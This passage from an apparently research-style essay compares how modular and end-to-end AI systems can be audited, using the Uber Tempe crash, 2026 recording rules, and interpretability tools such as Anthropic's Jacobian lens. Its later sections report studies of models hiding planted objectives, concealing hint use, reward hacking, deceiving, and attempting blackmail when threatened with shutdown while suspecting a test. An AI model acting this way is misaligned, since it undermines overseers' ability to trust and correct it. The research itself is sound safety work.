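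Engineers now replace A with a version that misses only scenes 4 and 5. The detector's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the robot's falls from 100% to 80%. In scenes 4 and 5, both detectors now report that nobody is there, as they do in the five empty scenes. No amount of training can teach a later module that receives only these two outputs to distinguish scenes 4 and 5 from the empty ones.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, found a similar effect in a system for detecting cars and pedestrians. The system uses two cameras side by side, and its first model measures how far each point shifts between the two images. This shift, called disparity, gives the distance:

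distance = C / disparity

where C depends on the cameras. If C is 400, a disparity of 40 means 10 metres and a disparity of 39 means 10.3 metres. A disparity of 8 means 50 metres, but 7 means 57. The same error of one unit therefore matters far more for distant objects.

The original model was trained to minimise errors in distance, which gave more weight to distant objects. The researchers replaced it with one trained to minimise errors in disparity, the measure they used to judge the model. The average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21, but when they retrained the car detector on the new output, the detector's score fell from 39.9 to 38.8 out of 100. The new model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were.

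The car detector scored 68.1 when given perfect disparities. A replacement test like Nushi and colleagues' would therefore have shown that the disparity model was well worth improving, but the first attempt to improve it would still have made the system worse.

The pedestrian results had a different cause. One pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6, even though the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisier data on distant pedestrians had interfered with the detector's training. When they left those pedestrians out of the training data, the new disparity model raised the score from 30.5 to 34.2. Changing the detector's training data had fixed a drop that first appeared when the disparity model changed.

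Some researchers still assume that better modules make a better system. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) makes this assumption to keep its analysis manageable. The assumption often holds in practice, as Wu and colleagues also say, but an auditor has to test it for each change.

*SETA* (2026) warns that the first component to fail in a sequence may not be the one that matters. It measures, over many tests, how strongly each component's failures are associated with failures of the whole system. *MoDitector* (2025) uses driving tests meant to expose failures that arise in one chosen module. Both methods suit a testing programme better than the investigation of a single accident.

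A fault in one component can affect several diagnostic checks, which makes its source harder to find. This happened in *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), when researchers made a sensor fail on an automated shuttle. Their software maps which checks depend on which components, so that engineers can trace the alarms back to the source. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorted 150 incidents in working AI systems into 23 types by how components had interacted. Isolating components, checking what passes between them and using automatic cut-offs together reduced average recovery time by 71%. The researchers measured this on faults they had planted, which are probably easier to isolate than a mismatch that has built up over years of retraining.

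### The Tempe crash, second by second

Self-driving cars are the deployed systems most similar to LeCun's design. In the usual modular version, a perception module detects objects, a prediction module forecasts their paths, and a planner chooses the car's path. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), the planner receives the predicted paths, map data and the car's position as input. An investigator can read all of these inputs.

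On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's records from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system detected and predicted. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when the system first detected her.

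| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | System's or operator's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, out of the car's way | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects her |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, out of the car's way | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
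| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, out of the car's way | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds a warning and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the steering wheel at 39 mph |

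Two of the system's rules explain its predictions. The system forecast an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the past positions. So each time the system relabeled the woman, it treated her as an object with no known movement, even though she had been walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

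Another rule explains the last 1.2 seconds. Uber had limited how hard the system could brake. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, it had also made the system wait one second in an emergency while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the wait, the system only slowed gradually.

The log contains enough data to estimate how much each fault mattered. The car could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and its braking could increase by no more than 5 metres per second cubed. Stopping from 44.6 mph within those limits takes about 42 metres. The recorded speeds put the car roughly 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, and 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds. A correct prediction at 2.5 seconds would have left just enough room to stop. Removing the one-second wait would have helped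 much less, because braking within the same limits from 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35.

So the most useful software fix was to path prediction. Uber changed the system to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, and to brake as hard as the limits allow even when it can't avoid the collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own claim, based on rerunning the crash that it had just redesigned the software to handle.

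The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, not a fault in any module. An inward-facing camera showed that she looked down six seconds before impact and kept looking down for about five. The NTSB also listed Uber's weak safety culture, including poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, as a contributing factor. Investigators learned about these failures from video, company procedures and staffing records, which they could have collected for any kind of driving software.

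The car also had a separate safety layer, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said the systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. An independent layer could have made up for faults in several of Uber's modules, but only if somebody had designed the connection between the two systems.

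### The same crash with an end-to-end driver

If one network had turned the camera images directly into steering and braking, investigators would still have had the speeds, the video of the operator and the time of her takeover, and the NTSB could have reached the same probable cause. But the columns for classification and predicted path would have been missing. Investigators would have known that the car hadn't braked for a woman in the road, but not whether the network had failed to detect her or had detected her and predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

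They could still experiment with a copy of the network and the recorded images, moving her to a crosswalk, removing the bicycle, or brightening the scene to see when the car would brake. If it braked whenever the bicycle was gone, they would know the bicycle made a difference. That would help engineers decide what further training the network needs, but it wouldn't lead them to a rule they could rewrite, whereas the table led to the rule about discarding past positions.

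*CorrectAD* (2025), a system for improving end-to-end driving software, sorts failures similarly. It gives an AI model videos from six directions and the planned path, and has it classify the cause of the collision as something in the foreground, something in the background or the weather. All three categories describe the scene rather than parts of the driving network. CorrectAD also prompts the model to simulate the planner's decision-making, so the answer is one network's guess about another. An investigator would want to test that guess by removing the supposed cause from the scene and checking whether the car then drove safely.

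A developer could train the end-to-end driver to also output a list of objects. This would restore the missing columns in the Tempe table, but they would explain the crash only if the driving depended on the list, which, as with a probe, isn't guaranteed. If the list feeds into the driving, investigators could test this by deleting an object from it and rerunning the system. If the list is only a side output, deleting an object changes nothing, and they have to edit the images or the network's internal activity instead.

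### What the 2026 rules require cars to record

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that they must have their safety management audited, monitor their cars after sale, and fit each one with a system that stores safety-relevant data.

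The rules leave the design of the software to the manufacturer. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft mandated no specific technology and set no numerical performance requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the forum's members heard that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the car is safe, than on pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer can therefore seek approval for either a modular or an end-to-end driver.

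The recording requirements mostly cover the car's behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises the guidance on the storage system, which has to record when the driving system switches on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for, or falls back to a safer state. It also has to record the car's motion and sensor information around an event such as a collision. The summary doesn't list predicted paths or rejected plans, which would explain a planner's choice.

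An amendment in May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Those images would have covered the whole 5.6 seconds in Tempe. But the woman became visible in the car's forward video only about two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the radar had detected her. Investigators with only the images would have had no sign that the system had been tracking her for most of that time, and might have blamed the darkness.

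A record of detected objects would have corrected that impression. In February 2026, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed changes that GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) describes as concerning "detected objects" and the precision of the recorded data. A requirement to record objects is easy to meet if the modules already exchange a list of them. The developer of an end-to-end driving system or a JEPA planner would have to train an extra output to produce the list, and regulators would need evidence that this output matched what the system used.

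There is also pressure to record less. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that storing non-essential data would raise costs. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has shortened its crash-reporting form, though it says it removed only items that aren't critical to safety. A rejected plan counts as essential if someone intends to explain the car's decision, but not if they only want to establish what the car did.

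### Readable interfaces or separate modules?

The Tempe investigation is good evidence that a log can help people find a fault, but unlike an end-to-end driver, Uber's system had separate modules that exchanged labels and paths people could read. A JEPA planner also has separate modules, but they don't exchange readable labels and paths.

If such a planner had been driving in Tempe, its log would contain a long list of numbers for 5.6 seconds before impact, more lists for the predicted states, and the cost of each plan. Investigators could see that driving straight had a low predicted cost until shortly before impact. But they could tell that the system predicted the woman would stay in the next lane only if someone had already built a probe for pedestrians' paths and tested it at night on people pushing bicycles.

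Latent interfaces also make the replacement test harder. Nushi and colleagues state that their method needs inputs and outputs that people can interpret. A worker can look at a photograph and delete a wrong word, such as "computer", from a list, but nobody can correct the numbers in a latent representation this way.

An auditor can still make some replacements, because copying numbers doesn't require understanding them. After the robot acts, the encoder processes a new image, and the auditor can substitute that representation for the one the world model predicted. If the plan's cost rises sharply, the prediction was an important part of the problem. This works only for the action the robot took, since no image exists of what would have followed the others. With a simulator, the auditor can test the other actions too. You et al. did this when they traced most of LeWorldModel's failures on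 TwoRoom to the cost. Their result is direct evidence that separate modules help to locate faults even when nobody can read what passes between them.

The encoder is the hardest module to check this way. If it leaves out glass doors, it leaves them out of every image, so investigators have no correct representation to copy in. Strohm and colleagues could find their encoder's fault with a probe because the simulator gave them the disc's true position. After a crash on a real road, investigators would have to work out the true positions from other sensors.

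Researchers could separate the effects of modules and readable interfaces by building the same planner twice, once with object lists and once with latent representations, and planting the same faults in both. Auditors who didn't know where the faults were would try to find them. If they did nearly as well with the latent version, the Tempe record would be stronger evidence for LeCun's design than it is now.

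Readable interfaces can contribute to the faults they make easy to find, as the labels in the Tempe table did. Uber's system had to put every object into one of four classes, and a woman pushing a bicycle across the middle of a road didn't fit its rules for any of them. Each time the label changed, the system lost information its sensors had already collected. A latent representation has no labels to switch between and might have kept a continuous record of her movement.

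## How far can language models be inspected and corrected?

A language model agent can leave a complete record of the text it read and wrote, but not a table like the one from the Tempe crash, because no part of it is dedicated to classifying objects or predicting paths. The text often includes reasoning in plain English, which an auditor can read without building a probe. It is harder to find out whether that reasoning produced the action.

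### Written reasoning

Developers train reasoning models to write out their working, called a chain of thought, before answering. The model reads this back as input, so it can use the text like scratch paper. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it mentions whatever influenced the answer.

Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question, then switches to C when the researchers ask again and add that a professor thinks the answer is C. A faithful chain of thought would mention the professor. If the chain of thought gives only chemical reasons for choosing C, an auditor who relies on it will have the wrong explanation for the answer.

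*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this kind of test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of their cases, depending on the model. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues used the same kinds of hint and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures are rough, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

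In a keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time in their written reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in the answers they gave the user. An auditor therefore needs access to the reasoning, and a company that shows customers only the final answer withholds the text where models more often acknowledge hints.

Multiple-choice questions may make written reasoning look less useful than it is, because a model can often choose between four answers without writing anything down. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues) that the hardest tasks take more steps than a model can complete in one pass through its layers. This strongly favors writing down intermediate results. An agent that spends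 an hour looking for a way into a computer system, for example, will probably have to write down what it has found. Nanda expects models to do this less reliably as they learn to do more in a single pass.

Training can also weaken the link between reasoning and behaviour. Young reports that Chen and colleagues trained models that learned to exploit hints for reward but mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

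### The Jacobian lens

An auditor can also examine the model's internal activity, in addition to its written reasoning. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the Jacobian lens, a method for turning that activity into words (Gurnee et al., *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

As a language model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each word, and every layer updates the list. After the last layer, the model uses a fixed matrix, W, to turn the list into a score for every entry in its vocabulary. Applying W to an earlier layer often gives nonsense, because the layers in between change how the model represents things. The lens corrects for this in three steps:

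1. For one layer, a program calculates how a very small change in the activity h would change the final activity, both at the same word and at later ones.
2. It averages the result over a thousand ordinary texts, which gives a matrix J.
3. To read the activity at that layer, it multiplies h by J, rescales the result and applies W.

In symbols,

word scores = W · norm(Jh)

The highest-scoring words are the ones this activity tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many texts identifies concepts the model is generally primed to produce words about, even if they never appear in the current text.

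For example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens gave "spider", a word that appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. *J-Space* (2026) repeats the test with a similar sentence on Gemma, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The lens's top word in layers 22 to 24 was "spiders". Applying W directly gave "spider" only after layer 26.

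### Swapping France for China

A readable word might still be a by-product that the model never uses, so Gurnee and colleagues also edited the activity. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the model's activity. Suppose the activity in the middle of a question about France is

h = 3 × (France direction) + 0.5 × (China direction) + everything else

The edit exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else alone:

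new h = 0.5 × (France direction) + 3 × (China direction) + everything else

After this swap, the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that it gave the yuan as the currency. The same edit changed every answer, so the calculations behind them must all have used the same record of the country. In V-JEPA 2, by comparison, researchers had to change about 20 directions together to alter a probe's reading of one ball's motion.

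Over 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, the model gave the answer that matched the new word 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. Countries were the easiest to swap and number words the hardest. In a separate test of 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, like the one about the spider, swaps worked 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

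Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much of the information a probe detects is used by the model. They built probes for the unstated intermediate steps in answering 90 questions, then split each probe into a combination of the lens's word directions, which typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, and a remainder. Swapping the word-direction part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the word directions fixed. Most of what the probes detected was therefore not used in the model's reasoning, and the lens helped to separate out the part that was.

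### What the lens misses

A language model does a lot that the lens can't detect. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal activity. When asked for a famous author in that language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It evidently had another record of the language that the edit didn't change.

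In another test, the model had to start new lines at the right width, which requires counting the characters in each line as it writes. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, although they did appear when the researchers asked for the count. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might also fail to appear in the lens, so they don't claim that watching the words in the lens is enough to monitor a model.

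The lens also has trouble with concepts that have no single-word name, and it gives only a list of words, without showing how they relate. If a language model controlled the robot with the coffee cup and the lens gave "person", "cup" and "close", an auditor couldn't tell whether the cup was close to the person or to the edge of a table. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some readings from later layers make no sense either.

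Nanda, one of the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment on the paper, assessed the method and repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company. The tests on translation and spelling mistakes worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions that require an intermediate step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so those results don't show that Qwen used that step.

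Nanda was persuaded that models keep a kind of working memory and that the lens can partly read it. He expects the lens to miss important things and produce false positives, and considers it better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. The lens also takes few resources to build. His team built its version from 25 short texts, and an auditor with a copy of the model's weights could do the same without the developer's help.

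### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a way of turning internal activity into whole sentences, called a natural language autoencoder. One network describes the activity in words. A second network receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. Training reduces the difference between the two:

error = ‖h − Rebuild(Describe(h))‖²

If the reconstruction is close to h, the description must contain most of the information in h. A description can also express relations that a list of words can't, such as which object is near the person.

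But a low error doesn't mean every statement in the description is true. The second network needs only enough clues to reconstruct the numbers, and it could learn to use an odd choice of words as a clue, much as the concept models described earlier encoded extra information in their decimals. Gurnee and colleagues note that methods of this kind require many more resources than the lens and are more likely to describe things that aren't in the activity. An auditor could test a doubtful statement by making the corresponding edit to the activity and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

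### Why a vocabulary helps

The lens depends on the matrix W, which turns a language model's activity into a score for each word. Training makes these scores meaningful because the model's error rises whenever it gives the wrong word a high score. Each direction in the lens therefore corresponds to a word. A JEPA has no comparable matrix linking its activity to words.

An auditor could still calculate how a small change in a JEPA's state estimate would affect the cost of each plan. The auditor might find that a change in one direction raises the cost of going left, but couldn't tell from the calculation whether that direction represents a person, a table or a shadow.

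Probes can identify quantities in a JEPA, but only those that somebody has chosen and measured in advance, whereas the lens can turn up a word that nobody was looking for. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web and received fabricated results about Anthropic. It ignored them and reported other news, without explaining why. At that point the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests the model had classified the results as a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text planted in its input. Nanda wrote that he wouldn't have thought of this explanation on first reading.

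Gurnee and colleagues suggest that language models reason in a word-like format because they can only produce words. If so, a system that produces movements may organise its activity around movements and spatial layouts, many of which have no short description in words. Gurnee and colleagues also predict that language models able to generate images could develop a visual part to their working memory. The advantage would then be limited to models that mainly read and write text, and might shrink as those models learn to do other things.

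### Robot policies without a useful vocabulary

Vision-language-action models are end-to-end models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that reading a model's internal activity through its output, which is possible when the output is text, doesn't work when the output is a movement. One such model, OpenVLA, does write its actions as tokens, but each token stands for one of 256 steps on a scale, so an auditor who decoded them would get numbers rather than words.

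Researchers have instead tried sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features:

error = ‖h − reconstruction‖² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

Ideally, each feature tracks one thing, such as a gripper closing. The features come without labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each one means.

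Jin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on OpenVLA and on π0.5, a newer model with a separate part for producing actions. They first replaced each model's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, to check that nothing important was missing. They then removed single features that had changed at key moments in the task, such as a grasp. The table gives average success rates for one layer of each part.

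| Part of the robot's model | Normal | With the reconstruction | With one feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, late layer | 68% | 35% | 49% |
| π0.5, vision and language part | 97% | 98% | 94% |
| π0.5, action part | 96% | 96% | 0% |

The OpenVLA reconstruction captured more than 99% of the variance in the model's activity, but the robot's success rate still fell by half. Small reconstruction errors can shift an action to a neighbouring value, and these shifts add up as the robot moves. In π0.5, removing a feature had almost no effect in one part of the model and stopped the robot from succeeding at all in the other, so neither result explains what the feature was for.

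Gentler edits worked better. When Jin and colleagues strengthened one randomly chosen feature in π0.5's action part by 50%, the robot lifted a bowl about 6 centimetres higher and still succeeded every time. They could adjust the robot's behaviour without knowing what the feature represented.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) made more progress on naming features in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. Swann and colleagues had earlier found that at most one feature in ten was general, and that the rest responded to particular scenes or recordings. Ahmed and colleagues thought this was partly because the method averaged activity over each whole image and relied on people to name the features. They instead processed each part of the image separately and chose names from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". They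 kept a feature's name only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active in new recordings.

Researchers tested whether OpenVLA used the named features by holding one feature at a high value while the simulated robot moved. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, the same kind of edit moved the arm along the right axis but in the opposite direction. An engineer who uses an accurately named feature to control a robot can therefore get the opposite of the intended movement.

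Auditors can sometimes use named features to answer the kind of question investigators would have had if an end-to-end model had been driving the car in Tempe. Suppose a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. The error may be in the policy's estimate of the bowl's position or in its timing. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the error is in the timing. In simulation tests of π0.5, a monitor using these features caught 99% of failures, compared with 95% for one using all of the model's activity, and raised half as many false alarms.

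Identifying the type of failure was much harder. The explanations gave the right type for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and about a third of π0.5's. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which didn't distinguish some stages of the task. Detecting a failure helps in stopping a robot, but an engineer needs to know the type of failure to repair it.

The names in this study came from a simulator that recorded which objects the robot had touched or lifted. On a real robot, they came from joint sensors and outlines of objects in the camera images. An auditor would need the same kind of labelled data to build probes for a JEPA. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) takes the method closer to LeCun's design by training sparse autoencoders on the predicted futures of world-action models, which both predict and act. People labelled a sample of the features by hand, and a program used those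 labels to classify the rest.

### Searching for a planted objective

An audit of an ordinary language model is hard to judge because nobody knows everything there is to find. Researchers therefore train models with a known fault and test whether auditors can discover it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used reward models, the programs that developers often use to score a language model's answers during training, as the subject of the fault. They trained a model to believe that reward models give higher scores to answers with odd features, such as recipes that contain chocolate, and to seek those scores while hiding that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found this objective, and the fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data.

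Gurnee and colleagues later examined the same model with their lens. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words, even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the objective. When they applied W directly to the same activity, they found neither word.

This test was easier than a real audit because the researchers already knew which two words mattered. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to pick them out from ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant". Nanda was still impressed, because the original investigation had taken many researchers a while. But he warned that training a model to have a hidden objective can keep that objective constantly active in the model, so a fault that arose naturally might be harder to spot.

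Anthropic also gave the lens to an automated auditing agent. According to Nanda, the lens did somewhat better than sparse autoencoders and about as well as natural language autoencoders in some settings, but much worse at finding reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating. He wasn't sure the answers used to mark the agent were right, because they relied on natural language autoencoders.

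### Explaining good behaviour

A model that behaves well in a test may do so because it has recognised the test. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the scenario, before the model had written anything.

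The researchers removed the directions for those words and similar ones, such as "scenario" and "simulation", and reran the test. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its suspicion had therefore probably contributed to its good behaviour, although it still refused in most runs on the grounds that blackmail was wrong.

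Nanda is more cautious about this experiment than about the ones with single-word answers. Removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write that word, and what a model has written affects what it does next. The edit might have worked by changing the written reasoning rather than by removing an unstated belief.

### Replaying an incident

Auditors can also study an incident by rerunning it with one thing changed. Suppose a language model agent is given internet access for a security test and submits malicious code to a real software project outside the test.

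The model may have mistaken the project for part of the exercise. To test this, the investigators could replay the scenario many times and, in half of the runs, tell the model that the project belongs to people unconnected with the test. If it attacked just as often in those runs, a misunderstanding about the target probably doesn't explain the attack. They could also ask the model separately whether such an attack would be harmful. If it usually answered yes, ignorance of the harm probably doesn't explain the attack either.

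The replay resembles changing one number in a planner's log and rerunning the decision, but a language model's answers vary between runs, so investigators have to compare rates over many runs. They don't need access to the weights, and the change can be a sentence that anyone can read. The replay finds the circumstances in which a model misbehaves, but not the part of the network responsible. The investigators could rule out some explanations, but they had no formula to inspect to find the right one.

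Suppose a newer model attacks less often in the replay but says more often that it is being tested. Given the blackmail experiment, an auditor couldn't take the lower rate as proof that the newer model was better. The auditor would need to repeat the test in a form the model didn't recognise, or remove the signs of recognition from its activity and compare the results.

### Correcting a model by training

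When the coffee robot passed too close to somebody, the auditor could calculate that a weight above 0.4 would make it take the detour. A language model has no weight for honesty that an engineer could raise in the same way. Developers usually correct a model with further training, which changes many parameters at once, and then test it to find out how far the correction extends.

The correction can fail to extend beyond the situations used in training. MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately trained a model in a way that led it to cheat on programming tasks, then gave it safety training. Afterward, the model behaved well in tests that resembled ordinary conversation but still misbehaved when it worked on code as an agent. When Gurnee and colleagues examined the model on 40 ordinary programming requests, the lens still gave words such as "secretly" and "fraud", though less often than before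 the safety training. A developer who had tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved. An auditor should therefore ask which situations the developer used in training and which ones the tests covered.

Editing a model's activity while it runs is closer to changing a cost, because it leaves the weights unchanged, but it isn't yet reliable enough to serve as a repair. At normal strength, more than half of the 192 word swaps failed to produce the intended answer, even though the questions were simple and had known answers.

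Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to design a correction and check why it worked. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 start 10,000 tasks, interrupted it partway through each, and asked it a question such as what the most honest thing to do would be. They trained it to reply with a reflection based on Anthropic's principles. They did not train it on the rest of the task or ask it to reflect in the later tests.

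In one test, the model had to summarise a job in which an agent failed to find a software bug and invented one. Scores ran from 0 for admitting this to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "honestly" and "truth" became more common in the lens. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score back to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score at 0.25. This is unusually good evidence about a correction because it links the improvement to a particular change inside the model.

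The result was less clear in a second test, where the model played professionals with secret instructions to deceive. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the related words raised it to 0.23. But removing them also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48. Some of the improvement remained after the removal, so it must have come from changes those words didn't capture. Gurnee and colleagues don't yet know how widely this kind of training carries over to other situations.
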